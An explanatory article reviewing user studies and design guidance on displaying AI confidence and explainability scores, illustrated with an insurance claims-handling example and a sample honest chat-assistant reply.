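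Each person looked at 15 cases and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The top 10% at estimating accuracy earned a £1.50 bonus. Before the task, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident examples, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, along with a warning that small changes to a photo could alter the prediction.

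Ventura and colleagues deliberately included cases with conflicting cues, such as the one with a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11. If people took the reliability score seriously, they should have trusted that prediction less than one with the same melanoma score and a reliability score of 90. The published analysis doesn't report whether they did. The researchers left the effect of conflicting cues for later work and made the data public.

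Ratings of trust and trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.93, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy 0.91, and trust and estimated accuracy 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Ventura and colleagues infer that people may not reliably distinguish these ideas without guidance. That seems likely for trust and trustworthiness, which even researchers define in conflicting ways. But it is sensible to trust a prediction more if you think it is accurate, so a high correlation between those two ratings isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. The correlations also don't show that people confused the melanoma score with the reliability score, because nobody asked them what either meant.

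Unexpectedly, people who received the warning rated their trust about 6 points higher than people who saw no examples, and their estimates of accuracy were also about 6 points higher. Openness about the system's weaknesses may have made it seem more trustworthy, but the warned group had also seen two examples, which may explain some of the difference.

Ventura and colleagues predicted that people's trust would become better calibrated with practice, but they found no evidence that it did. Trust fell slightly over the 15 cases, but the trend was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for what people had seen beforehand. They also tried to model changes in calibration directly but couldn't get reliable results. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the participants didn't learn which lesions were melanomas. For example, someone who trusted the prediction with a reliability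 score of 11 couldn't find out whether that was a mistake.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience mattered more than the introduction, because the set of 15 cases a person happened to see explained far more of the differences in calibration. For trust, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation on average, and the introduction about 3%. Much of that 31% may come from how they measured calibration. They used the distance between a person's ratings and the model's performance, in most comparisons its performance on that person's own cases. If everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose cases the model got 70% right would seem perfectly calibrated, and people whose cases it got 50% right would be off by 20 points, although neither group had learned anything. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation.

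Feedback on whether a response was correct can outweigh a confidence score. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's response to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw its confidence, which in one version was either 85% or 30%. Indicators of confidence and sources had a small effect on people's perceptions, but this disappeared once they learned whether the response was correct. The handler may never get such feedback, since a customer whose claim is wrongly rejected might give up.

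All 418 people saw the same panel, which is the experiment's biggest limitation for judging a pair of scores. No group saw the melanoma score without the reliability score, so the experiment can't show whether the second score made anyone more cautious, trusting or confused.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied a confidence value and an explainability score independently, so the evidence on how people use the two together is indirect. A direct test would keep the answers and explanations the same and assign both numbers at random. For example, some people would see 85% confidence with 95% explainability, and others would see 85% with 40%, 50% with 95% or 50% with 40%. Researchers could then measure how much the explainability score affects how often people accept an answer at the same level of confidence. They would also need both right and wrong answers,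 and a group that saw only the confidence value.

A few studies have tested parts of this design. The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* varied the AI's certainty and the kind of explanation, but it didn't score the explanations. People were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6), whichever kind of explanation they read. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) compared explanations that showed the uncertainty in their feature attributions with explanations that suppressed it.

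Gor and colleagues analysed confidence values and explanations together in the trivia tournament. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Those explanations had no scores either, and the teams were experts who could often judge the evidence themselves.

The result of the missing experiment is hard to predict. A confidence value might make the explainability score less influential, because people would already have a number that addresses their main question. In He and colleagues' study, the explanation scores were the only numbers available, which may have given them more influence than they would have beside a confidence value. But people could also read two high numbers as independent confirmation, so the handler who sees 85% and 95% might be more willing to reject the claim than one who sees only the 85%.

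## Ways to present the two scores

Until someone runs that experiment, designers have to choose a display based on indirect evidence. The table shows five options as they might look on the claims handler's screen.

| Option | What the handler sees | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled numbers | "Chance the decision is right: 85%. Share of the reason found in the file: 95%." | Reading the support score as a second confidence value |
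| One combined number | "Decisions like this one were right 95% of the time." | Averaging or multiplying the two scores |
| Words naming a failed check | "Not confirmed: the address on the plumber's report." | Accepting a reason because most of it checks out |
| Marks on the unsupported parts | The stated reason, with "slow leak" in red | Reading past an unsupported claim |
| Confidence value only | "Chance the decision is right: 85%." Engineers keep the explainability score. | Taking a good explanation for a right answer |

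### Two numbers or one

Showing two labelled numbers gives users the most information, but it depends on them reading the labels. When He and colleagues changed the label on a score, people mostly made the same decisions, so clearer wording may not be enough. People who saw both of the study's scores judged answers slightly less accurately than those who saw only the product of the two, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Both scores were ratings of the explanation, so the study didn't test what happens when one of them is a confidence score for the answer.

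A single number avoids the labelling problem if it shows how often past decisions with the same pair of scores were right, rather than an average of the two percentages. But some pairs will be rare, which makes their figures less precise. In the example of 1,000 answers, only 144 had high confidence and a low explainability score, so their 75% accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The insurer would also have to update these figures whenever the mix of claims changed.

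The combined number also hides the source of the doubt. If a decision gets 75% because the file doesn't support the stated reason, the handler should search the file, but searching won't help much if the score is 75% because the case is borderline. The closest user test is of He and colleagues' product score, which did best of all their displays. But they multiplied two explanation scores without adjusting the result to match past accuracy, so the benefit of that adjustment is still unknown.

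### Naming the detail that failed

He and colleagues also tried replacing the numbers with words. For Visual Fidelity, people saw up to two details that the checking model had confirmed in the picture and up to two that it hadn't. For Contrastiveness, they saw the other answers that the explanation implied with a probability of at least 0.5. For the photo that the model placed at noon, for example, the list would have included "afternoon", which had a probability of 0.72.

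In this table, the figure for the number comes first and the figure for the words second. Accuracy leaves out "unsure" replies.

| Score and pictures | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Fidelity, everyday pictures | 62.9% → 68.6% | 58.7% → 45.3% | 10.0% → 11.3% |
| Visual Fidelity, photos by blind and low-vision people | 64.7% → 69.1% | 44.7% → 42.0% | 19.3% → 13.3% |
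| Contrastiveness, everyday pictures | 64.1% → 61.3% | 56.7% → 56.7% | 8.7% → 16.0% |
| Both scores, everyday pictures | 66.4% → 67.2% | 48.7% → 46.0% | 11.3% → 14.0% |

Words helped for Visual Fidelity, probably because people could judge whether the unconfirmed detail mattered, whereas the score gives every detail equal weight.

Showing Contrastiveness in words made people reject nearly twice as many right answers without helping them catch any more wrong ones. A list of alternatives doesn't show how strong each one is, so an alternative with a probability of 0.5 looks the same as one with 0.98. The list can also contain the wrong alternatives. When the model called a crowded surface "empty", the other options were "barren" and "minimalist", so the list probably contained those two near-synonyms and not the right answer, "crowded".

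The paper's results don't fully support its introduction, which presents descriptions as a general improvement over numbers. In the supplementary study, people judged each answer in three stages. On everyday pictures, those who saw words for Visual Fidelity finished with 62.3% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for those who saw the number. The list of alternatives did badly there too, with accuracy falling from 63.1% after people read the explanation to 59.5% after they also saw the list, although more of them had committed to a verdict by then. An insurer would have reasonable grounds to name an unconfirmed detail, but not to list every other decision the explanation might fit.

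### Marking the unsupported parts

Highlighting puts the warning on the claim itself. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of highlighting styles with 104 employees of a large technology company. Everyone saw the same question about Beyoncé's films, a paragraph from Wikipedia and an answer that was about half wrong. One of its mistakes was to list Foxxy Cleopatra, the character Beyoncé played, as a co-star.

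Do and colleagues marked the answer in three ways. One version coloured every part on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5, and the third printed the scores as numbers. Each version came in two forms, one scoring whole phrases and the other individual words. The scores rated agreement with the Wikipedia paragraph, so they are support scores, although the researchers called them factuality scores.

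All six designs raised people's trust in the system, from 2.6 out of 7 without marks to between 3.2 and 3.6. Three of the four coloured designs also made the answer seem significantly easier to check, while the printed numbers didn't. Do and colleagues recommend colouring every phrase, mainly because people ranked that design highest. But its ratings for trust and ease of checking didn't differ significantly from those of the other marked designs.

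Trust rose for an answer that was half wrong, but Do and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people had rated the unmarked answer as accurate. The 87 people who hadn't rated it as accurate trusted the system more once it flagged the errors, and the 17 who had rated it as accurate trusted it less. That pattern is sensible, but the researchers wrote the scores by hand, so the marks were always right. A real checker might mark an error such as "Foxxy Cleopatra" green, which could make it harder to notice than with no colours. The study also didn't measure whether people found more errors.

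Do and colleagues also tested numbered references and highlighted passages as ways to link the answer to its source. Both raised trust, but they made the answer seem harder to check (3.8 out of 7, down from 4.3), and some people found them overwhelming. Everyone already had the short source paragraph in front of them, so links would probably be more useful in a long claim file.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports the experiment by Kim and colleagues on clickable sources. Sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, while explanations increased reliance on both. But when an explanation contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong answers than they did with a consistent explanation or none. A display that points out contradictions, such as two different addresses in the claim file, might also reduce reliance on wrong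 answers, though a highlight might not work as well as an inconsistency that people notice themselves.

### Explaining why the model is unsure

Words can explain a confidence value too. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, describe a method that divides a model's uncertainty among the features of its input. The model first compresses the input into a short internal summary, and a second network tries to rebuild the input from it. Large errors suggest that the case is unlike the training data. The software weights each feature's error by how much the feature mattered to the prediction:

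> Uncertainty = sum over all features of (rebuilding error × share of importance)

In one example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but had a good diet. The uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of that came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry wasn't enough and that doctors would need to know how much the man smoked. A confidence value alone wouldn't have pointed to that missing information. (The 0.916 isn't a 91.6% chance of error, because the formula doesn't produce a probability.)

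Wang and colleagues then asked five medical experts to assess a model's classifications of nine blood cells. Three classifications were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts saw the image, the classification and the uncertainty score. They agreed with the wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses.

The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone can't prevent over-reliance. That is true in at least one sense, because half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, and an expert who always followed the score would have accepted them. But the paper doesn't report how the 12 responses divide between high and low uncertainty, and no group worked without the score, so the score may have prevented some mistakes.

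Next, the experts saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the classification was right and fall when it was wrong and uncertainty was high. The results were mixed for wrong classifications with low uncertainty. In four of the 15 responses to these, the expert became more confident in the wrong answer and said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts. So an explanation of uncertainty can reassure people just because they agree with it. The study is best treated as a pilot, because it had five experts, who reported only whether their confidence had changed.

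### Advice from Google and NIST

Google PAIR advises designers to show confidence only if it would change what the user does, since few people would act differently at 85.8% than at 87%. Its guidebook offers several formats:

- Categories such as high, medium and low should come with a clear action for each.
- A list of alternative answers is especially useful when confidence is low.
- Percentages are risky because a novice may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task.
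- Charts often suit experts in a particular field better than the general public.

The guidebook also recommends telling people what information the system lacks. In its example, a running app shows a warning that its evening routes don't take street lighting into account. The guidebook has no advice on scores for explanations.

The experiments support the caution about charts, since nurses who planned shifts misread a band of uncertainty around a forecast. Students who saw the probability of each option got mixed results, so listing alternatives isn't a reliable remedy. The guidebook draws partly on dozens of Google's own user studies, but their details are proprietary, so outsiders can't check how strong that evidence is.

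Google PAIR's most useful advice is to test a display on the people who will use it. However, its sample questions ask how much users trust a recommendation and how satisfied they are with the explanation. Users could rate a display highly on both while accepting more wrong answers, so an insurer should also check users' decisions on old claims with known outcomes.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is relevant to deciding who should see which score. It distinguishes an explanation of how a system produced its output from an interpretation of what the output means for a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the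 driver should take the car to a mechanic. Broniatowski argues that explanations mainly serve developers, while interpretations are more useful to regulators and ordinary users, though people differ in how much detail they want.

Broniatowski also warns that a graphic isn't automatically easier to understand, and that it needs base rates and meaningful thresholds. For the handler, the base rate might be how often the model is right overall, and a threshold might be the confidence below which a second person must review the claim. The report reviews psychology research and doesn't test displays itself, but it cites an experiment in which making a model more transparent didn't improve people's predictions, and may have made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes by giving them too much information.

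The other NIST report, by Phillips and colleagues, separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, which is a good reason to give the two different kinds of label. It adds that the right measure of an explanation's accuracy may depend on the audience. A brief explanation can suit a customer but leave out details an engineer needs, so a label like "Explainability 95%" that is fair for the customer might mislead the engineer.

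Phillips and colleagues also propose that a system should detect when a case is beyond its limits and not give an answer. If someone gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, it should report that it found no bird. An insurer could likewise withhold the suggested rejection when the address on the plumber's report doesn't match the policy. Like Broniatowski's distinction, this is a principle for designers, not the result of a user test.

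### Keeping the score behind the scenes

Whether to withhold an explainability score depends on what it measures. The product score from He et al. helped people judge answers, so hiding a support score that separates right answers from wrong ones would deprive users of useful information. Faithfulness scores have a much weaker link to correctness, so a handler would lose little by not seeing them.

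Engineers still need those scores, since a low one might reveal that the model rejects claims because of the postcode. When the score is low, the software could also hide the stated reason and send the claim to a reviewer. Faithfulness also matters to customers, even if they never see the score. Broniatowski quotes a US rule that requires lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered" when they turn someone down, so a convincing but false reason would break the rule. Insurers may face different rules, but their customers also need the real reason if they want to contest a rejection.

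### The insurance display, rewritten

If the insurer has confirmed that the 85% is calibrated, it could replace the original screen with this:

> The suggested decision is to reject the claim. Of 200 past suggestions with this level of confidence, 170 were right and 30 were wrong. The reason for rejecting is that the plumber's report describes a slow leak, which the policy excludes. Both statements match the documents. The system did not check whether the report is for this address or whether the policy makes an exception. Both are worth checking before you reject the claim, by comparing the addresses on the report and the policy and reading the exceptions to the exclusion.

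The 85% now appears as a track record, which makes the 30 mistakes harder to overlook. Instead of the 95%, the handler sees what the software compared with the file and what it left out. "Grounds for rejecting" replaces "Reason" because the insurer may not know whether the slow leak led the model to reject the claim. In the case where the plumber mixed up two addresses, the last line would direct the handler straight to the mistake.

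Handlers will soon stop noticing a warning that appears on every claim, though. It would be better for the software to compare the addresses and show a warning only when they differ. The insurer could test the new screen by giving some handlers the old version and others the new one, using claims whose correct outcome it already knows. It should count the wrong rejections that handlers accept and the right ones they overturn.

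### When someone asks a chat assistant for both numbers

Suppose the customer pastes part of the policy and the rejection letter into a chat assistant. The customer asks whether the damage is covered, and wants a confidence score and an explainability score with the answer. The assistant could reply:

> It's probably not covered. I'd put that at about 70%, but this is my own estimate, and I have no record of how often my estimates turn out to be right. The policy excludes slow leaks, and according to the letter, the plumber found one. I'm also assuming that no exception applies. An explainability score could measure how much of my explanation your documents support, or how accurately my explanation describes the way I reached the answer. Your documents support two of my three points. I couldn't confirm the one about exceptions because the pages you pasted stop before that section. I did this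 check myself, so I could have missed something. I haven't measured how accurately my explanation describes the way I reached the answer, and any number I gave you for that would be a guess. Neither figure measures whether the plumber was right, so I'd ask the insurer for the full report and check that it's about your home.

This reply gives the customer a number wherever the assistant has a basis for one. "Two points out of three" is also harder to mistake for a chance of being right than "67%", and it leads directly to the missing pages. The 70% is the weakest part, and if the company that runs the assistant has tested the assistant's stated confidence on similar questions, the reply should give that track record instead.
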